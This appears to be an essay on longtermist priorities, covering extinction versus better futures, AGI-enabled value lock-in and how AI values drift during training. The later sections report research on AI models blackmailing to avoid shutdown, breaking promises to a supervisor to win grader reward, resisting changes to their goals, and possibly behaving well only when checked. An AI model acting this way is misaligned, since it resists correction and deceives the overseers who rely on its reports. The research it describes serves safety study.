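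Mogensen doubts the biological half of the argument. Citing the philosopher Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence*, he finds it reasonably plausible that evolution doesn't tend towards technological cultures like ours, so very few other lineages would produce one. If the chance of another species rebuilding civilisation is 10%, the chance that the region stays empty is 45%. Because Mogensen thinks a successor species is so unlikely, he suggests that an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end, even though it would probably spare most other species.

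MacAskill's own estimates have changed. In the March 2025 debate, he gave a 1% to 5% chance that Earth would pass a point this century after which it would never again produce technological life. Fourteen months later, he gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. Neither estimate counts an AI takeover as the end of civilisation, because the AIs would presumably go on to settle space themselves.

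None of this would bring humanity back. A reader who cares about human beings in particular, and not only about whether someone flourishes in this region of space, can accept every number above and still call extinction fully irreversible.

### AI takeover compares two civilisations

Many people who prioritise preventing extinction also work to prevent misaligned AI from seizing control. MacAskill argues that these positions are hard to reconcile. If AI systems disempower or even kill humanity, they will probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling this bad for the long-term future requires judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse all comparisons between other outcomes, such as American and Chinese dominance.

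In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi argue that someone who believes only extinction has lasting effects should maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives, even if that civilisation consists of AI systems. This person would have no long-term reason to work on alignment, which is Ord's highest priority.

MacAskill also thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasons that present-day civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough. Tristan Katz objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

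The argument is weaker if the machines have no experiences. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, David Manheim thought takeover by non-sentient AI was the most likely default. A universe full of such machines might contain nothing of value, and someone can prefer human survival to that without making fine comparisons between flourishing societies. Someone can also be confident that human and alien goals differ greatly while having no idea how to rank two human futures. MacAskill replies that human-directed futures probably vary dramatically in value too, but that may be true even if no one can tell which ones are better. His comparison refutes the claim that extinction is the only outcome worth judging, but each judgement about another outcome still needs its own evidence.

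### Survival times flourishing

If futures with survivors can differ greatly, improving them might achieve a lot. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell offer a simple model for estimating how much in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They define "Surviving", or *S*, as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing", or *F*, is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids such a loss, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. The expected value of the future is then roughly *S* × *F*.

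MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates the model with *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

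The ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), and it is extremely sensitive to the inputs.

| Surviving (*S*) | Flourishing (*F*) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

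The ranking reverses for anyone who expects survivors to do nearly as well as possible. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 90%, raising *S* to 100% gains 18 points, while raising *F* to 100% gains only 8. Most of the disagreement about the model is therefore about *F*, which depends on moral theory as much as on forecasting. People will set *F* high if they think a happy, peaceful solar system already captures most possible value, and probably low if they think value keeps growing with every star put to its best use.

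*S* and *F* may also be linked. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Before anything happens, the average *F* is 10%. Now suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. The chance that this is the badly run world is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, so the expected *F* falls to

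0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

The rescue is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed, because the worlds that need saving tend to be in poor shape.

What people should work on depends on how neglected and difficult a problem is, as well as its size. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that flourishing is about 100 times larger as a problem than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Neglect and difficulty roughly cancel, so their figures would put flourishing far ahead. But they claim only that it is of at least comparable priority, and they describe difficulty as the least certain part of the estimate.

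### Why some still put extinction first

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that progress would be difficult. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, and a company can fund alignment research. The obvious steps on space or AI rights require laws, often international ones, and some would be opposed by people who would lose out. Several of these questions will also become pressing only late in an intelligence explosion, when early work may be irrelevant. In the Forethought supplement, he and Trammell reply that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. That precedent is encouraging, but progress in those fields took many years, and they admit that superintelligence might arrive before similar work on flourishing produces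 results.

Preventing extinction also appeals to people who agree on little else, and rival governments can support it without agreeing on what the world should become. Tyler John, a researcher who took part in Tremlett's debate, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. MacAskill accepts that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition but treats this as a sign that it will receive attention anyway. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for ordinary public spending can be applied to a catastrophe of that scale.

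The agreement also extends only to the people now alive, whom almost everyone wants to save. Some hold that creating additional happy people doesn't make the world better, so for them the loss of future generations isn't part of what makes extinction bad. Michael St Jules, who leans towards this view, concluded that longtermists should care more about how well future beings live, because those beings could vastly outnumber the billions whom extinction would kill. Wide support for preventing extinction is a good practical reason to work on it, but it isn't evidence that extinction matters most for the distant future.

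Hutchinson remains undecided because of doubts about prediction. She has a strong intuition that people can hardly ever affect the far future on purpose, but questions whether an intuition from ordinary history would hold after superintelligence arrives. She now gives risks other than extinction somewhat higher priority, but worries that she is partly following fashion. In reply, MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at a February 2026 summit on existential security. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second, though he warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

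One response to the doubt is to postpone permanent choices instead of trying to pick the best one. MacAskill's proposals for expiry dates and delayed space claims are meant to do this. Delay can also have unforeseen effects, but it requires less knowledge of what a good future looks like.

The doubt also applies more strongly to some entries than to others. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and few of us need a theory of value to prefer a future without a permanent regime that tortures its enemies for entertainment. It is much harder to say whether auctioning star systems would produce a better civilisation than dividing them equally.

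## How could an AI system keep the same values for millions of years?

Governments that were meant to last forever have changed or fallen for a few recurring reasons. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. New inventions help new ideas spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Soldiers and officials abandon leaders they no longer support. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes, so past failures are weak evidence about how long a future institution could last.

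Removing a single cause of change might have little effect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

"AGI and Lock-In" mainly claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution to pursue some set of values, and gave it the means to defend itself, AGI could enable it to keep pursuing those values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The claim requires AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. The institution would have to keep an exact record of its values, act on that record faithfully, and survive whatever might destroy it.

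### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only part of what its authors thought. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about technologies that didn't exist when it was written. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead of a text. The mind might be an emulation (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about how to handle difficult cases. Centuries later, officials could run the stored mind and ask it about a new dilemma.

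This method could preserve complicated values, such as a commitment to democratic decisions, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. It wouldn't work for value systems under which lock-in is wrong, or for those that require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, so a computer can copy it exactly. Hardware occasionally corrupts a digit, but an institution can keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority.

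Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in any given period. A single copy survives a million periods with probability

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so there is a 63% chance that it has failed by then. Now suppose the institution keeps three independent copies and repairs them by majority vote at the end of each period. The record is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same period, which has a probability of about

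3 × 0.000001² = 3 in a trillion.

Over a million periods, the chance of losing the record is about 3 in a million. Two extra copies reduce the risk roughly 200,000-fold.

The economist Philip Trammell asked Finnveden and colleagues how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about eight million billion bits) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden assumed the error rate of ordinary computer memory and a daily majority vote among the copies of each bit to correct errors. An unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for that long. Storing each bit three times would still leave a million or more errors in the petabyte, but storing it five times would give a 99.99% chance of no errors.

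To guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, he added five separate sites. Each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its data on any day and would be restored within a day. With 99.96% probability, at least one site would then be working at all times. The whole scheme takes 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less cautious rivals. Finnveden thought this would be a serious disadvantage if all data were backed up this way, but a small one if only a few crucial files were, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

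These figures depend on the copies failing independently. In the three-copy example, suppose that once in a billion periods a flaw in shared software corrupts two copies in the same way. Over a million periods, this adds a 0.1% chance of failure, more than 300 times the risk from independent errors. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that no code can protect a computer from a meteor that destroys all of it, so they would spread copies across the Earth, and eventually across space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy every copy. Even storage requires a working institution, because somebody must keep supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines.

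### Acting on the record

Today, institutions have to rely on people, who want things besides the institution's goals, such as status and survival. AGI systems could do all the work needed to keep an institution running. Their designers might leave out competing desires, test the systems in simulated emergencies, and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly.

This works only if the systems are aligned with the institution's goal. In Finnveden and colleagues' sense, an aligned system pursues the goal competently and may act badly by accident, but never deliberately undermines the institution. Backups and votes can absorb occasional accidents, but if most of the systems planned to defeat those safeguards, the loyal ones might not survive.

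Nobody yet knows how to build AGI that is reliably aligned in this way. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that people could find an adequate solution with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that people will. If people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI may end up ruling instead of humans.

Even a system that starts out aligned has to learn about a changing world, and learning might cause value drift, an unintended change in what it pursues. If a system's goal were stored in a separate file that learning never altered, protecting that file would be enough. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden and colleagues wrote mainly with this harder case in mind. They suggest several safeguards that an institution could combine:

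- It could regularly return AI workers to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, which have had no chance to drift.
- Systems that needed long experience, such as researchers, could work under copies with less experience, which would have to approve each new design.
- Several systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on whether a plan was safe, much as some armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear weapon.

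A fresh copy still needs a briefing, and the briefing could change its judgement. An institution would have to distinguish drift from a reasonable response to new facts. Warning signs would include a conclusion that plainly contradicts the original values, or a verdict that depends on the order in which a system heard the arguments. The institution could check for drift by briefing many copies in different ways and letting them discuss the case.

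Less experienced copies could also review a fair summary of what a more experienced system had concluded, and raise an alarm if it had broken a rule they never wanted broken. But good decisions can sound terrible in summary, so the copies would need very strong evidence before overruling a better-informed system. Testers' values might also drift after they heard the same information as the system they were testing. If even a few testers noticed the drift, the institution could reset both the testers and the system.

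Voting works well against random errors but gives little protection against a flaw that every copy shares. The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' work. He imagined a civilisation committed to maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, so they accept it and build the new kind of mind.

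Finnveden broadly agreed that institutions that keep thinking about their values face this risk. They could check arguments repeatedly under different conditions, and he guessed that competent, open-minded civilisations would usually reach correct answers where correct answers exist. An institution could also ban its AI systems from doing anything resembling philosophy. He called that a bad idea, and Wei Dai doubted that an institution could do this without also stopping technology, because new technologies raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely.

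Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are less sure of this than of storage or defence. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no proof that they have found every source of drift. Storage and defence also depend on preventing drift, because aligned systems interpret the stored record, maintain the machines that hold it, and guard the institution. If people can't align such systems and keep them aligned, accurate storage preserves only the wording of the founders' aims.

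Some of the safeguards would also raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. AI systems might have moral status too, so an institution that constantly tested and reset them to keep its values could do great harm. Finnveden and his co-authors leave that question open, partly because unscrupulous founders might not care about the answer.

### Disasters, rebels and rivals

Most natural disasters are local, and an institution with copies and supplies around the world could recover from them. Finnveden and colleagues think the main worldwide danger from a rare natural event, such as an asteroid impact, is dust that blocks out the Sun for a few years. A well-prepared civilisation of machines could survive this with energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. In a few billion years the expanding Sun will end life on Earth, so an institution would have to settle space to last longer.

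Finnveden and his co-authors assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. AI systems produce its energy, goods and weapons, so human opponents can't bring it down by going on strike. They have to do something actively harmful, which loyal AI systems can watch for. In the most extreme arrangement short of replacing the whole population, one loyal AGI would watch each person at all times.

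They estimate that in 2022, $10 rented an hour on hardware about as powerful as a human brain, or more so. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about

8 billion × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $700 trillion

a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell 6-fold per decade, the annual cost would drop to about $19 trillion after twenty years. If it fell 300-fold, the cost would be about $2 trillion after ten. Progress with existing kinds of hardware may slow as it approaches physical limits, but AGI could also make the world much richer and speed up the search for alternatives.

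Far less surveillance might be enough. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring the most destructive weapons and from leaving to build a rival civilisation in space. It might also restrict dangerous technologies, or ideas that could destabilise its AI systems. It wouldn't generally need to control what people believed, because its essential workers would remain loyal.

Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty here. In a world with centralised power, a single attack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world could contain. Unaligned AI systems also pose a harder problem than human rebels, because a guard may not understand what a much more capable system is doing. The institution might therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban any system more capable than its own.

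The argument assumes from the start that the institution is dominant and has no rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that people could establish a world government or something similar if enough of the world wanted one; who might gain such power is a separate question. The assumption doesn't cover alien civilisations, which could be at least as powerful as the institution when they met. According to the models they cite, the first sighting of one is probably billions of years away, so aliens are unlikely to matter during the first few million years. A locked-in civilisation could survive contact if territory were much easier to defend than to take.

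No institution could preserve its values forever, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will eventually run out. An unexpected event affecting the whole universe could end the institution sooner. The expansion of space is predicted to put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach about 150 billion years from now. An institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never face outside interference again.

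### An AGI that enforces a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies the argument to a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government.

The power first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check whether the enforcing AGIs have kept their goals while learning. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret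 it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simpler version, in which the regime keeps a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replaces its AI workers with fresh copies of that model.

Suppose the constitution bans weapons of mass destruction. Ten thousand years later, engineers propose a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth, but could also push them towards it. Error correction has kept the original judge and its values intact, but the judge has never heard of such a machine. Officials brief many copies of the judge, presenting the arguments to each in a different order. If the copies agree that the machine is legal, the engineers can build it. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, a cautious institution might refuse permission. But refusal would leave the Earth exposed to asteroids, so it isn't necessarily the safer choice.

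The founders' wording would determine how permanent the laws are. An AGI could enforce a ban on all amendments, or a rule that citizens may change anything except their right to vote. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

Those exceptions can create conflicts. An institution might aim to stay in power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads most citizens to want a different government, the institution can't achieve all three aims. A constitution that doesn't rank such aims leaves the AGI, or whoever designed it, to decide which one to give up.

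MacAskill's example begins with a single dominant power, but he thinks a country that didn't dominate the world could do the same within its borders. The result could last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power.

### Why the system might resist changes to its goals

The founders might not have to build in all of this stability themselves. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their current goals unless people explicitly counteracted this. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 paper on the same subject, predicts that a chess-playing robot would resist being changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

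Bostrom later gave a more general version of the argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. This applies only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. A chess robot should abandon a poor opening, since that helps it win.

There are exceptions, one of which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits to Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. An agent in conflict with others might adopt a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and reveal that desire to deter attacks. An agent might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. And a defeated system may accept changes that preserve some of its original goals to avoid being destroyed.

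In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal will later fail to achieve it, but by then the goal is no longer the agent's, so they argue that the agent doesn't act irrationally at any point. Critics in a LessWrong discussion of the paper reply that the agent makes its mistake when it gives up the goal, because it still has the goal at that moment. One of them says an agent will normally resist changes to its goal if it judges every future state by the goal it has now. If it instead judges each future state by whatever goal it will have at the time, it would rather switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

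An AGI that has a reason to protect its goal is clearly more useful to an institution that wants permanence than one that doesn't. But its values may still drift if it can't tell that learning has altered them. And if the founders misdescribed their constitution during training, the AGI would have the same reason to resist a correction as to resist sabotage. Founders who want to allow amendments therefore have to make respect for the amendment process part of the AGI's goal from the start.

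### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop economic growth and technological progress to avoid disturbances. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

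The version they are most sure of could therefore also require some of the largest sacrifices. In the discussion with Finnveden and colleagues, Wei Dai argued that knowing lock-in is feasible is of little use unless we also know how much value would be lost. If the only way to lock in some values destroyed 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the feasibility. Great wealth would make stability easier to afford, but a society might still refuse to give up discovery if it values it.

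Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders couldn't later change. People might also reach similar values after enough reflection, in which case early choices would matter less. On the other hand, the world's values might stabilise with little or no deliberate effort once people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing and AI systems could serve any goal equally well.

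They also give a general reason to expect some features of society to become stable eventually. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody leaves, entry becomes almost certain over time. But at one in a thousand per year, the chance over a century is still less than 10%, so anyone arguing that lock-in will come soon has to show that AI would raise the yearly chance.

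## What could make the first systems' values change or stop mattering?

Whatever companies teach the first very capable AI systems about right and wrong could disappear at the next release, change as the systems learn, or lose out to rivals with fewer scruples. Companies now keep retraining a model during development, then replace it with a new one, sometimes within months. An institution built for permanence would instead reset its AI systems often and test them for drift. The first systems' values could also make no difference in the end if every thoughtful system eventually reaches the same values.

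### Replacing one model with the next

A developer that dislikes how a model behaves can train the next one differently, so a bad choice of values seems easy to correct. The usual objection is that each model now helps build its successor, so bad values could carry over.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a model's values can change, through training on conversations that an existing model wrote. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. To correct this, Anthropic researchers had Claude write example conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafted each user's question, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to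 fit. Models trained on the finished conversations misbehaved about 1% of the time in tests, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. Much of the benefit therefore came from an existing model's judgement about what the constitution required.

Flaws can pass down in the same way. The team also tried selecting training examples with the model Anthropic used to score Claude's answers, and got worse results than with a simpler filter. They suspect the scoring model, like Claude at the time, had poor judgement about such situations.

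Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how much of a trait survives ten generations. They trained a small open model to prefer owls, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, then repeated the process with that copy's output. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained model always mentioned owls. Its immediate successor did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model, without any of this training, never did in 300 attempts.

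After the first step, the preference weakened by about a tenth per generation. At that rate, another fifty generations would reduce it to about 0.1%. But Vo and colleagues also measured the internal trace of the preference in the models' activations, and found that this trace levelled off while the behaviour kept fading. When they removed the standard instructions that precede each conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the trace remained on every prompt. A developer who checked only behaviour might wrongly conclude that the trait had gone.

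The setup of these chains favoured inheritance. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their output would pass the filter, and every generation began from the same base model. Developers often change the base model, which should weaken transmission through numbers. Ordinary text may carry values better than numbers do. A company can also keep using the same constitution after retiring all the models it first trained on that document, which makes its values durable, though the company remains free to amend them.

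### Training that changes what a model pursues

Today's models don't store their goals separately from everything else they learn, so training for one purpose can change their behaviour in other ways. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how a trait that nobody meant to reward can spread during this process. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In a simplified form,

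change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts score 0.6 on average, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so one round of training in proportion to reward raises flattery by 3 percentage points, to 23%. If the difference in scores persists, flattery reaches 61% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty. Real training is more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched how traits changed in the language models they trained.

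A more worrying trait is wanting high scores from the grader. A model with this motive behaves exactly like one that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training.

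The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was given a task it couldn't finish without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
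|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

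*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), from the same team, describes a test of the method on three versions of another model, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that repeated the study in December on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

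Differences in the variety of training might explain such conflicting results. A trick that works on one kind of task earns no reward on the others, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations like this one quantitatively, because the debate has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

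Varied training can also help. When Anthropic added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to its safety exercises, the models improved faster on tests of misconduct. If the toy model is right, varied training favours whatever earns rewards in every setting, so its effect on values depends on whether the graders consistently reward good conduct.

### Lessons that carry over

Drift is less of a threat to good values if they can survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether they can in older Claude models, using fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity 22% of the time.

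Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar opportunities only reduced the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. The conversations about users' dilemmas achieved as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in them only gave advice and never had an opportunity to misbehave itself. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader audit for misconduct. Training directly on situations like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits.

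The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Training on a large, carefully made set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they prepared several versions of a small Claude model differently, then put them all through reinforcement learning. The versions that had read about the constitution kept their advantage throughout.

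But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the constitution. The experiment doesn't show whether the values would survive training that rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

There were signs that the lessons were tied to the character called Claude more than to the underlying system. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the test gave it a different name. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks.

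### How far the results reach

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to while its visible behaviour still looks right, and that a modest amount of text about good reasons can improve a model's conduct in situations the text never mentions. They don't give a rate of drift that anyone could extrapolate to superintelligence. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release, the Claude experiments used small and mid-sized models, and all the tests lasted a tiny fraction of the periods that matter for lock-in.

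Greater capability could also make the tests less informative. A system that pursues reward and understands its grader will behave well whenever it expects someone to check. Good test results would then not distinguish it from a system that behaves well because of its values, and further training may teach it only what its graders reward. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training rather than stating them in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. A superintelligent system might also recognise that the documents used in that training were invented.

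Drift might also slow as systems become more capable. Current models have little control over their own training, but a superintelligent one might protect its goals for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave. If so, the values it held when it gained that control would matter most. By then, training could already have replaced the values its developers first tried to teach.

### Whatever spreads fastest

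Even stable values can stop mattering if rivals overtake those who hold them. The researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies in competition will keep the AI agents that best help them win, and that selfish or deceptive agents may often have an advantage. The economist Robin Hanson had argued similarly in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that the interstellar settlers who put the most into rapid expansion would come to dominate the frontier, whatever their ancestors had wanted.

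The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes the general worry in his talk *Can goodness compete?*. Power wins competitions, and power isn't the same as goodness, so anyone willing to give up some goodness for more power becomes more likely to win. Enough rounds of competition could remove pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, and might even remove consciousness if unconscious workers turned out to be cheaper. Carlsmith thinks the hardest version involves "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. He warns that the argument is very abstract, and that it assumes a good future requires agents who are trying to bring it about to have some power.

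How much a better value system loses to a faster-growing one depends on the difference in their growth rates and how long the growth lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The locusts grow by 30% a year, and their rivals, who spend a little on things they enjoy, grow by 29%. MacAskill estimates that civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. From that starting point, the two groups would be using all of them after about 115 years, and the rivals would hold 29% of the total. If the same growth could somehow continue for 1,000 years, their share would be about 0.04%.

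A short race needn't eliminate good values if the losers can keep what they have. Patient groups could also reinvest everything during the race and spend on what they care about afterwards, so their values wouldn't slow them down. This works only if the race ends and the groups still have their original values. It wouldn't help if competing required them to give up something they couldn't suspend temporarily, such as their own consciousness.

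The first systems' values could affect whether such a race starts. Systems that look for agreements might be more likely to help rival countries negotiate limits than systems built only to win. Selection would then act on whichever values remained after those first decisions.

### Different starting points, one destination

Careful thought might lead most minds to the same values. Some philosophers think that ethical questions have correct answers, as arithmetic questions do. If they are right, a superintelligent system that started with crude values might find and correct its mistakes. Cooperation with agents in distant parts of a very large universe could also pull different systems towards similar policies.

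But a locust-like system might understand ethics perfectly and not care, just as MacAskill and Assadi's immortal dictator might. Other systems might refuse to reflect in case they changed their minds. Those that did reflect could disagree about what counts as a good argument, or settle on different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. Convergence also takes time, and whoever holds power might make permanent decisions before it is complete.

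Even if all reflective systems converged on the same values, it would still matter whether the first systems were reflective. Suppose reflection always leads to the best possible future, and a future without it is worth a tenth as much. If developers raise the chance that the first systems reflect from 50% to 60%, the expected value of the future rises from 55% to 64% of the best. Convergence would make most of a constitution's details unimportant, but the parts that encourage systems to keep reflecting would matter more.

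### Is AI character "a big deal"?

In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue for shaping early systems despite these doubts. By character they mean stable dispositions that affect how an AI system handles ethically significant choices. They argue that a handful of companies are in effect choosing the future workforce for all of humanity, from a range of personalities much wider than the range found among humans.

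Individuals have sometimes had to make critical decisions under pressure. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't pass it on. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special-forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. AI systems may soon hold comparable positions. A general planning a coup could tell an AI system to build a regiment of AI systems loyal only to him. It might comply if it obeys the law itself but has no rule against building systems that don't.

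The main counterargument is that developers have little choice over how their systems behave. Customers, governments and armies will demand certain behaviour, and users can rewrite instructions, split a forbidden task into harmless pieces or retrain a model. MacAskill and Davidson concede that an AI's character would probably have little effect on some decisions, such as how an AI company divides its computing power between safety and capability research. People would still make that decision, and market forces and the priorities of the company's leaders would matter much more than an AI adviser's nudges.

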